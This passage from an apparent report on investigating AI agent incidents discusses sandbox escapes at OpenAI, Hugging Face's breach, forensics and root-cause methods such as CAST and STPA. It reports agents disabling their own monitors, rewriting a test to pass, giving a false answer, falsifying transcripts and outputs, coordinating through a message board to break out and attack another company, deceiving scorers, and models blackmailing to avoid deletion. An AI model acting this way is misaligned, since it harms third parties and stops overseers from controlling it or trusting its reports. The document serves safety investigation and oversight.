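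Even an early page would not have guaranteed a stop, as the response to the June 27 alert showed.

### The new measures in September and October

On September 20, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Mediafax, the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

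Compared with July, detection was roughly 1,000 times faster, while stopping the run took a little under half as long. The delay in stopping it is also hard to reconcile with the 30-minute rule. OpenAI found that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some similar cases. In some cases, an agent's failure to find the information it wanted was taken as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had reached outside services. The company has been revising its procedures for stopping runs.

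In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own monitoring. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) describes two cases. In one, on October 3, a researcher had told an agent not to send messages while it worked with employee feedback from Slack. When a monitor interrupted the work, the agent treated the instruction as covering the monitor's alerts too and had a helper agent switch them off. The monitor kept recording its findings, but the alerts no longer reached anyone.

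On October 6, an agent moving code between projects had been warned by another agent not to disable monitoring, even temporarily. Its helper removed the monitor anyway and rewrote a test to check that the monitor was absent instead of present. When a person asked about it, the main agent gave an answer that OpenAI calls false.

OpenAI caught both cases the same day. Neither reached the top severity level, so neither triggered an automatic stop. The company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI does not yet know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. It has since strengthened the automatic review of its internal coding work to stop attempts to disable a monitor, and is building a system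 to end any job that lacks required monitoring.

The October cases suggest another test for a reviewer, which works regardless of the agents' motives. The lab can send a harmless test event through each monitor every few minutes and have a separate system raise an alarm if the expected alert does not arrive. The reviewer would then switch off a monitor without warning and time how long it takes someone to notice.

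## What evidence does an investigator need when the actor is a model?

After a lab stops a run, an investigator has to work out what the agent did and why. Ordinary digital forensics, the examination of computers for evidence, is enough to establish most of what the agent did. To explain why, the investigator also needs records that few forensic examiners have had to collect, such as the exact version of the model and the data that shaped it.

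### The ordinary part of the work

Examiners start by making a disk image, an exact copy of everything on a disk, including traces of deleted files. They work on the copy and compute its digital fingerprint, so anyone can check later whether it has changed. They also keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. They build the timeline from server, firewall and login logs, after correcting for differences between the systems' clocks.

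If a lab deletes each container when its run ends, a responder who stops an agent's run may also erase the files the agent wrote. It is safer to disconnect the container from the network, then copy its disk and memory before shutting it down.

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes preserving evidence the first priority, before a preferred explanation becomes the official account. Two cases from 2026 support this. Hugging Face initially thought the agents had wanted the test's solutions, but the agents' reasoning later made that less likely. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its own incidents within about six weeks.

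Investigators also have to check that their tools will work on material from a real attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume this. Safety filters hampered both teams that studied the July breach. Hugging Face had to switch to another model, and Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers.

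### What a model adds to the evidence

A model's weights normally stay the same while it runs, so a lab that has kept the right records can rerun the same model in almost the same situation. Investigators can't do this with a human suspect, whose state of mind has usually changed by the time they arrive.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | How the same model behaves in further runs | It is no help if nobody may run it |
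| Prompts and task files | What the lab asked for, allowed and forbade | The agent may have picked up other instructions on the way |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent could do, and which errors it met | Written permissions may differ from what worked |
| Sampling settings | How much chance entered into each output | The same settings do not guarantee the same output |
| Snapshot of the environment | Which files, services and accounts the agent found | Outside services keep changing |
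| Full transcript | The order of reasoning, actions and results | It may have gaps, and the reasoning may mislead |
| Training data and rewards | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | The link to one particular action is hard to prove |
| Network and server logs, including the victim's | What reached other systems | They contain actions without reasons |
| Staff messages and on-call records | Who knew what, and who decided | People make many decisions without writing them down |

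An investigator needs to identify the exact checkpoint, not just the model's name, because a lab can update a model without renaming it. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. An outside investigator would need a log of those changes to know where to begin.

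### Why a rerun is not a replay

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. Another setting, the seed, is the number the software uses to generate its random draws.

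The longer a run is, the less likely a rerun is to reproduce it exactly. If a rerun has a 99% chance of repeating the original action at each step, it would match a run of 100 actions about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The Claude Opus 4.7 agent took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found a real company, and at that rate a rerun would match all of them about once in 70 million attempts. Fixing the seed and setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it, because a busy server processes requests in groups, and the grouping can slightly alter the arithmetic.

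The environment is hard to restore as well. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists the saved transcript and file system snapshots as the minimum needed to reproduce an incident. These are not enough if the agent used live external services. A second language model could simulate those services, but its responses may differ from the real ones.

An investigator can use reruns to estimate how often a model takes a given action. She starts many copies of the model from the same point in the transcript and counts how many take that action, then changes one detail and counts again. Anthropic did this when it tested how warnings affected Opus 4.7. This comparison is good evidence that a missing warning mattered, but it cannot prove what a particular run would have done with the warning.

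Studying rare behaviour takes a very large number of reruns. If an action never occurs in 100 reruns, its true rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate about 600 agents in a 20,000-agent evaluation would take it. Rerunning a single agent also leaves out the influence of other agents. To study the July message board this way, an investigator would have to run hundreds of agents together, in an environment secure enough to contain agents that have already escaped from another.

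### The 2025 framework for agent incidents

With the records in hand, an investigator needs a way to turn them into possible causes. The framework that Ezell and colleagues published in 2025 adapts methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation. It has three groups of factors:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
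- Contextual factors belong to the particular use: the task, the tools, and the information the agent finds or lacks.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or carries out an action.

The framework uses these categories to describe visible behaviour and suggest hypotheses. Despite the name of the last group, it does not assume that agents have human-like minds.

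Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. The scaffolding did not filter out the instructions, which is a system factor, and Copilot could read an inbox that strangers could write to, which is a contextual factor. The cognitive error is uncertain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have recognised the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Outsiders could not tell which, because Microsoft had not published the logs or the model's reasoning.

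The framework therefore lists which records belong in every incident report and which more sensitive ones developers should keep and give to investigators on request.

| Category | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Parts that contain nothing sensitive, or redacted copies | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
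| System | Exact version, public documentation, and settings such as temperature and seed | Training data and methods, test results, and a log of changes; in severe cases, access to the model itself |
| Tools | Name, version, purpose and access requirements | Every attempted action, the response, any errors, and how the agent got access |

Developers may delete the records before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some business customers to keep nothing. Anthropic's January 2026 incident came to light in August, so a 30-day limit on its test transcripts would have destroyed the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or could do more harm, as in cyber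 evaluations, even if nobody has reported a problem.

### One agent's run

Wijk and colleagues give enough detail to apply the framework to the agent that founded the main message board in July. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. By about 23:00 on July 8, it had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to exploit could not reveal the flag, because the program discarded the affected output. It left a message in the package mirror asking other agents for ideas. The next morning it noticed a restricted dataset of CyberGym runs on Hugging Face and mentioned it on the board, and other agents began looking for credentials. Wijk and colleagues believe this started the search that led to the attack.

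The contextual factors are fairly clear. The agent had an apparently impossible task and a shared service it could write to. It had also read about a scoring check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include. The system factors are less certain because the investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI had trained the main research model to be highly persistent, and one researcher noted that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. It is a hypothesis that either factor influenced this run.

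The agent also misunderstood at least two things. It believed the scorer would apply the check, and it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, when its own messages had inspired many of them. Its decision to ask other agents for help is harder to classify, because it may have misunderstood the limits of its task or understood them and gone ahead anyway.

Each group of factors needs a different fix. OpenAI could change the training, isolate the mirror and remove broken tasks, or tell agents exactly how it scores them. Stopping this one agent would probably not have prevented the others from communicating, because a smaller message board had been active for about five hours before the agent posted.

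The framework is less suited to explaining how about 700 agents came to act together. It has no separate category for one agent's influence on another, so messages from the board would count as information that each agent found. It also leaves out decisions by the lab's staff, such as letting the June run continue. Explaining those decisions requires models of organisational causes.

### Two reconstructions of the July breach

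Hugging Face worked from logs on the outside machine that the agents had used as a base. According to the summary that Schneier reprints, the company recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13.

The total covers more than the break-in itself. noze gives daily counts of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 actions. The first two days account for about 28% of the actions and came before credentials were first taken from Hugging Face's server on July 11. The total may also be too low, because agents that acted by another route would not appear in that machine's logs.

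OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1.2 million entries from the message board, many of them fragments of larger files. After joining the fragments, the investigators counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They estimated that the unclassified remainder held a few thousand more, which brought their total to over 70,000.

OpenAI supplied the set of about 1,300 transcripts in stages. It first provided about 285 from a search for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted gaps, it added an overlapping set of 1,196 from a search for every agent that had used the main board. The larger set is better evidence about the group, because a search for signs of the intrusion would tend to miss agents that used the board but did not attack anyone.

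The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of API credits, which pay for running a model through the company's programming interface. The credits came to roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them all in six days.

### The limits of that reconstruction

Some data was missing because agents had also communicated outside the main board and container resets had removed parts of many transcripts. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the actions that produced them, and from this they estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

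The AI agents that did most of the reading were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for people to check thoroughly.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description, but the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

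All of these analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident they would have detected any. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the method would fail catastrophically if the models were scheming together. This is a fair objection to relying on the method in future, but it is not evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol misled anyone in this case. Running a second analysis with an unrelated open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers would reduce the risk without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. Investigators could also include transcripts whose contents they already know, to see what the AI analysts miss.

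Wijk and colleagues could not run the main research model, which was behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it ruled out reruns. A lab could contain a model and still allow reruns by keeping a copy that investigators may run only on an isolated network.

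### Records that the agent cannot change

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The standard response in security engineering is to keep records where the party they describe cannot alter them. A separate system should write the log, using an account that neither the agent nor the research team controls, and store it where entries can be added but not changed. The lab can also regularly send fingerprints of the log to an outside organisation, so that later changes can be detected even if the lab's own administrators make them.

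In an October 6, 2026 post, METR argued that labs should treat observability tools, which let people see what a system is doing, as security-critical infrastructure. A lab's logging system would then get the same access limits, tests and alarms as its password store.

An investigator also has to know whether any records are missing, as they were in Anthropic's first review, which overlooked the January case. Comparing the list of transcripts with an independent record of activity, such as bills for computing time, could have revealed that some sessions were missing.

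### Is written reasoning good evidence of motive?

A model's motive affects which remedy will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes code meant to monitor it. If the model was only trying to make a program faster, a filter that blocks deletions until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would look for a way around the filter.

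The essay calls a harmful act misalignment if the system knew it was going against its user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm. Wijk and colleagues report that the July agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the attack to help the board's research and were generally inclined to help other agents. If the agents' written reasoning is accurate, the attack was misalignment.

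A model's written reasoning can be wrong about what drives its behavior. In an experiment by Hopman and colleagues, models facing deletion blackmailed people, and self-preservation seemed to be the motive. The prompt had told each model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they resorted to blackmail.

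The essay lists ten alarming cases in which a closer look produced a more benign explanation. The cases were selected to make that point, so an investigator cannot use them to estimate how often the alarming explanation is right.

The agents' reasoning from July is probably better evidence than most. Wijk and colleagues found that agents hoping to deceive the scorer did not seem interested in manipulating their chain of thought. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. The agents' reasoning also fits what they did, since they kept investigating the scorer after they had worked out how to produce the flag.

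The safest approach is to use the model's written reasoning as a source of hypotheses and then test them. In an example from the essay, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, to make a small change to a software library, but a checking program blocked the change because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check against its instructions. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

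The model cheated less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if it was avoiding work. It never advised others to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had thought that it was supposed to do so itself. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose the narrower review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was avoiding work, but found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would disapprove. They add that the model might have recognised or misunderstood the test.

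An investigator should also have someone read the model's actions and results without its reasoning. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident once it could no longer see the reasoning, and a fluent justification may mislead a person in the same way.

### What a root-cause study would need

Even a reliable account of a model's motive does not explain how the model came to have it. In July 2026, METR listed what outside researchers would need to find out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which goes well beyond what Wijk and colleagues had.

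| What METR asks for | What researchers could find out | What the July investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | What each agent did and saw | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | How the lab built and ran the models | Conversations with nine researchers |
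| Classifiers run over training data | How often similar incidents happened in training | None; training was outside the agreed scope |
| Ablations, for the most thorough studies | Whether particular training data caused the behaviour | None |

Researchers would search the training data by having a model check each episode for a particular behaviour, such as an agent trying to reach a system outside its task. They could then compare the rewards of the flagged episodes with those of the rest. OpenAI's review of one training run had already found some unwanted behaviour that earned rewards. Such a search can establish that the behaviour and the rewards occurred together, but an agent may have been rewarded for another part of its work.

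An ablation tests the cause directly. Researchers remove the suspect training episodes, retrain the model and give both versions the same tests. Anthropic already had a similar pair, two versions of Mythos 5 trained with and without exercises in accepting failure.

Researchers also need ordinary runs to tell whether an incident was a rare accident or part of a pattern. The Decoder reports that METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in May 2026 in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents under an initial eight-week agreement and is to receive transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

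METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Ablations could be the most expensive part, because retraining a frontier model from scratch takes enormous computing power. Researchers could save money by repeating only the last stage of training or using a smaller model, but a smaller model may be unable to break out of anything, whatever its training rewarded.

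## Which methods of finding causes carry over from other industries?

Even with complete records, an investigator has to decide which of thousands of events and decisions count as causes. Factories, missile programmes, nuclear plants and airlines have developed methods for this, and the choice of method affects the answer. An investigation could trace the July breach to a software flaw in the package mirror or to the decision to restart the tests.

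### Asking "why" repeatedly

Taiichi Ohno, the engineer behind Toyota's production system, described the simplest method in his 1978 book on the system. The investigator asks why the problem occurred, then asks why of each answer, for about five rounds. In Ohno's example, a machine stopped because an overload blew a fuse. The overload occurred because a bearing didn't have enough oil. The oil pump was weak because its shaft was worn, and the shaft was worn because no strainer kept out metal scrap. An investigator who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse, and the machine would soon stop again.

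The method takes minutes and often reveals a maintenance or design problem behind a visible fault. Its main weakness is that each question gets only one answer. In July, the agents reached Hugging Face because they had internet access. They had access because the mirror relayed their requests, and it relayed them because of a flaw that neither its maker nor OpenAI had found. This chain ends with patching the flaw, but a second investigator could ask why the agents tried to get out at all and end with the impossible tasks in the test.

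Both chains are accurate, but an investigator who finds one may stop looking. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls this "root cause seduction". Believing in a single root cause gives an illusion of control, and the organisation keeps fixing symptoms while the same accident recurs.

### Fault trees

Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman missile might launch by accident, and the nuclear industry later adopted them. The analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and lists its immediate causes. An OR gate joins causes if any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way until the tree reaches basic events whose probability someone can estimate.

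For July, the top event could be "an agent in a sandbox reaches an outside website". An OR gate would join the possible routes, such as the mirror and the web cache. The mirror's branch would be an AND gate with three conditions: agents can send the mirror requests, the mirror has a flaw they can exploit, and it can connect to the internet. The smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event are called minimal cut sets, and preventing any one event in a set stops that combination from producing the top event.

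The tree helps an investigator compare remedies. Suppose the mirror has eight unknown flaws that could let agents out, and agents have a 10% chance of finding each one during a test, independently of the others. The probability that they find at least one is about 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). Fixing one flaw lowers this only to about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷), while removing the mirror's internet connection blocks every route in that branch. OpenAI's repairs in early July were closer to the first remedy.

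A fault tree contains only the events its analyst thought of, and few analysts would have included agents that pass messages in folder names. The probabilities of these events are also hard to estimate for a new model. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that a safety standard for road vehicles recommends an adapted form of fault tree alongside other methods, but argues that such simple methods often leave out complex relations between causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), Mylius showed in 2024 how language models can read reports of AI incidents and suggest causes for their fault trees. This may add causes the analyst missed, but a model that reads only the report cannot confirm which causes were real.

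### Reason's holes in successive barriers

In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason set out the basis of what later became known as the Swiss cheese model of accidents. In the model, each barrier is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors made by the people doing the work. Others are latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which may do no harm for years.

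The investigator lists the barriers that should have stopped the accident, finds the weakness in each, and traces it back to earlier decisions. In July, the containers shared a mirror, the outbound network controls trusted that mirror, and nobody had turned on chain-of-thought monitoring for these tests. All three were latent conditions. The on-call staff's advice on June 27 to let the run continue was closer to an active failure. This method is useful because it shifts attention from the engineer on duty to the people who designed the environment.

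OpenAI's explanation resembles Reason's account of accidents. The company attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But none of the three was rare. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any model, OpenAI had trained its models to persist, and agents had been exchanging notes since May. Because these conditions were lasting, they would probably have coincided eventually.

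Investigators who use the Swiss cheese model can miss connections between barriers. In July, the mirror was a weakness in both the container isolation and the network controls, so counting them as two independent barriers would have overstated the protection.

### CAST and the failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). In a paper on its underlying accident model, STAMP, Leveson argues that investigators should go beyond assigning blame and learn as much as possible about all the factors, including social and organisational ones. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* builds the model on three ideas:

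- A safety constraint is a condition that the system must maintain.
- The control structure is the hierarchy of people and devices that enforce the constraints. Instructions go down through it and feedback comes back up.
- A process model is a controller's picture of what it controls. A thermostat with a faulty sensor will keep heating a hot room because its picture is wrong.

A CAST investigation starts with the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented it. The investigators then draw the control structure. For each controller, they establish its responsibilities, what information it had and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they check the whole structure for poor communication, conflicting responsibilities and gradual changes that nobody noticed.

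A CAST analysis takes much longer than asking why five times. Entropic Thoughts, a blog that recommends CAST, accepts that organisations will analyse fewer accidents this way but expects them to prevent more. CAST can also produce a long list of causes without showing which mattered most, and it depends on interviews with people who may not want to talk.

### The July breach as a control problem

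The loss in July was the intrusion into Hugging Face. The hazard was that agents under test could act on outside systems. The constraint was therefore to keep agents inside the test environment and, if any got out, to stop them before they did harm.

OpenAI has not published an organization chart, so the order of the rows below is partly an inference. Everything in the last column is an inference.

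| Controller | What it controls | Information it had, according to published accounts | Why its action may have seemed reasonable (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Oversight of safety and security | It oversaw the review after the breach; nothing is public about earlier signals | It could act only on what reached it |
| Executives | Priorities, staff and safeguards | Regular reports during the July response; nothing is public about earlier ones | A model never meant for release may have drawn less scrutiny |
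| Leaders of incident response | Repairs | On July 5, that someone had taken over the mirror; not the importance of the message board | They thought they had fixed the problem |
| On-call staff | First response to alerts | On June 27, that test agents were scanning the network and using the mirror for messages and access | Hacking is normal in a hacking test |
| Researchers | Tasks, tools and reasoning budgets | In May, one team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | It looked like familiar cheating |
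| Sandbox and network controls | Where traffic may go | Requests from a trusted package service | Their designers expected package requests to be harmless |
| Agents | Their own tool use | Tasks that looked impossible, and a paper describing a strict scorer | Deceiving the scorer looked like the only way to pass |

Two remarks by OpenAI support the inference about the researchers. The company says that most of the cheating it sees in training consists of finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and that some shortcuts are desirable. It also acknowledges that new agent behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A research team could therefore have seen an agent searching for a file online without thinking of it as a breach.

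The timing helps explain the on-call staff's advice. Agents had become administrators of the mirror only the evening before the June 27 alert, and the first confirmed run of their scripts came on June 29. OpenAI first mentions finding evidence of the takeover in its account of July 5, so in June the staff may have seen that a test was misbehaving without realizing that agents had taken over the server. But they did know that agents were using the mirror to get into the network, and only an interview could show why that didn't worry them more.

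The response leaders had repaired the mirror and reported the flaw to its maker. Restarting on July 7 made sense if the problem was a faulty product. But by then their understanding of the agents was out of date, because the main model had already trained alongside the first message board. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart.

Less is known about the top of the structure. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said in July that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI's later plan extends alignment evaluations to models it uses only internally, which suggests it had previously concentrated on models it meant to release.

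Several communication failures connect these decisions. Researchers and on-call staff each knew about the message board, but neither group's news reached the response leaders. The ExploitGym paper had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI describes checking this as part of its investigation, but it is not public whether anyone there had checked before July. OpenAI also did not make its scoring clear to the agents, which prepared for a check that did not exist. OpenAI lists difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among its explanations.

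### What this adds to "an unknown flaw was exploited"

OpenAI had already acted on the explanation that agents exploited an unknown flaw. It closed that flaw, but agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror went online. The CAST analysis leads to recommendations that would still apply if the next flaw were in another product. These include testing for messages between runs before any restart, giving researchers and security staff a single place to report strange behaviour, and reviewing the environment again whenever a model's training changes.

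OpenAI arrived at some of these ideas without publishing a CAST analysis. Its August plan includes a shared escalation process and clearer authority over restarts, so CAST may have only a modest advantage over a careful internal review. The larger gap is in explaining why staff made the decisions they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially no employee reasoning. Without that reasoning, the last column of the table is guesswork.

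Hindsight makes the gap harder to fill. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. That is accurate, but an investigator also has to ask how those signs looked to staff among everything else they saw that week. Legal pressure may discourage people from answering. According to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, Senator Josh Hawley called the decision to continue testing "reckless". TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı* reports a lawsuit in which California's attorney general argues that the attack was foreseeable.

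CAST does not settle such claims. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a certified record of agents' actions that could support both a blame-free investigation and a separate decision about who was responsible. The record would help investigators establish the agents' part in an incident, but not why an engineer let a run continue.

### Are accidents like this unavoidable?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. His argument, which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, depends on two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, one step quickly follows another, with little slack or time to intervene. When a system has both properties, small failures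 combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them.

Perrow doubted that better safety devices would solve this, because each device adds new interactions. He thought reorganising would not be enough either, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, tight coupling requires strict central control, and no organisation could fully provide both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

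Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with few serious accidents, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that carriers had a strict formal hierarchy, but during busy operations authority moved to the people with the relevant expertise. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flights. This suggested that an organisation can combine central and local control after all. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) challenged this view with a history of near misses in the US nuclear forces, whose good safety record was partly due to luck.

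Perrow's idea of complexity fits an AI lab well. OpenAI's package service became a message board and a route to the internet, and nobody had planned for either. His idea of tight coupling fits less well, because a reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, while a paused evaluation stays paused. Nothing physical forced OpenAI to resume testing on July 7. The system becomes tightly coupled once agents hold another company's credentials, because they can then do damage faster than people can respond. Accidents at a lab therefore look more avoidable than those in Perrow's reactors, provided staff stop early.

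High-reliability organisations use such opportunities because junior staff report problems and senior staff listen. That did not happen at OpenAI in May and June, and more recent events raise doubts about whether it will. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says they repeatedly broke its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three say current employees are afraid to speak up.

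OpenAI has not published the specific reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, the lab becomes less reliable if employees now hesitate to report problems. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* adds that another researcher, David Robinson, resigned and criticised the company's risk culture. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among senior staff elsewhere in the company. Spreading the work could bring expertise closer to daily operations, but it could also leave nobody with a complete view of the risks.

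### An agent that works against the barrier

A common objection to borrowing these methods is that they were made for parts that break and people who make mistakes, whereas an agent searches for a way past the safeguards. This is a serious problem for fault trees, because the probabilities in the tree then depend on the agent's choices. Repairing one pump does not make another more likely to fail, but an agent that finds one route closed may try the next. Reason's model has a similar problem, because an agent does not have to wait for the holes in successive defences to line up by chance.

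The objection is weaker against CAST and its sister method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which analysts use before an accident to find out how one could happen. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* assumes that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between parts that have not failed. *STPA Primer* contrasts this with older techniques based on reliability theory, which look for components that break. In the message-board case, for example, agents used a credential and a folder function much as the software allowed, so an analyst looking only for broken parts would have found nothing wrong.

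Agents pose a harder problem for CAST and STPA because they can change the control structure while the analyst is still relying on the old diagram. They can falsify the feedback people receive. Wijk and colleagues report that agents replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so that a transcript could show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI had given them.

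Agents can also create a control structure of their own. In a random sample of 30 agents from the July message board, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator. Some agents recruited others that had little budget left, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but help the group. An analyst who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would not have predicted this.

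The method is still useful after these findings, but it needs changes. For every line in the diagram, the analyst can ask whether an agent could cut it or forge what passes along it, and also whether the agent could add new lines. The analyst needs to repeat the analysis whenever the lab trains a more capable model or connects another service. People may still overlook routes that agents would find, so the analyst should add the results of any automated attack tests to the diagram.

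### Trials on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that frontier AI companies had published safety frameworks but did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. He applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a scenario from a published safety case, which argued that a lab could keep an untrusted AI agent under control.

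In STPA, the analyst first identifies losses and hazards, then draws the control structure, as in CAST. The analyst then lists unsafe control actions, which are instructions that would create a hazard in some situation. An instruction can be missing, harmful in itself, badly timed, or stopped too soon or continued too long. OpenAI's response to its agents included most of these. Nobody gave an order to stop on June 27, the restart on July 7 created a new hazard, and the order to stop on July 19 came more than five hours after the alert. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen, for example because a monitor's warning never reached the person in charge.

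Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He recommends using it alongside capability thresholds, model evaluations and emergency procedures, or to check their coverage. His result is encouraging but limited, because he worked from a hypothetical scenario. A stronger test would have two teams, one with STPA and one without, predict which routes agents will find in the same lab environment, and then count each team's correct predictions.

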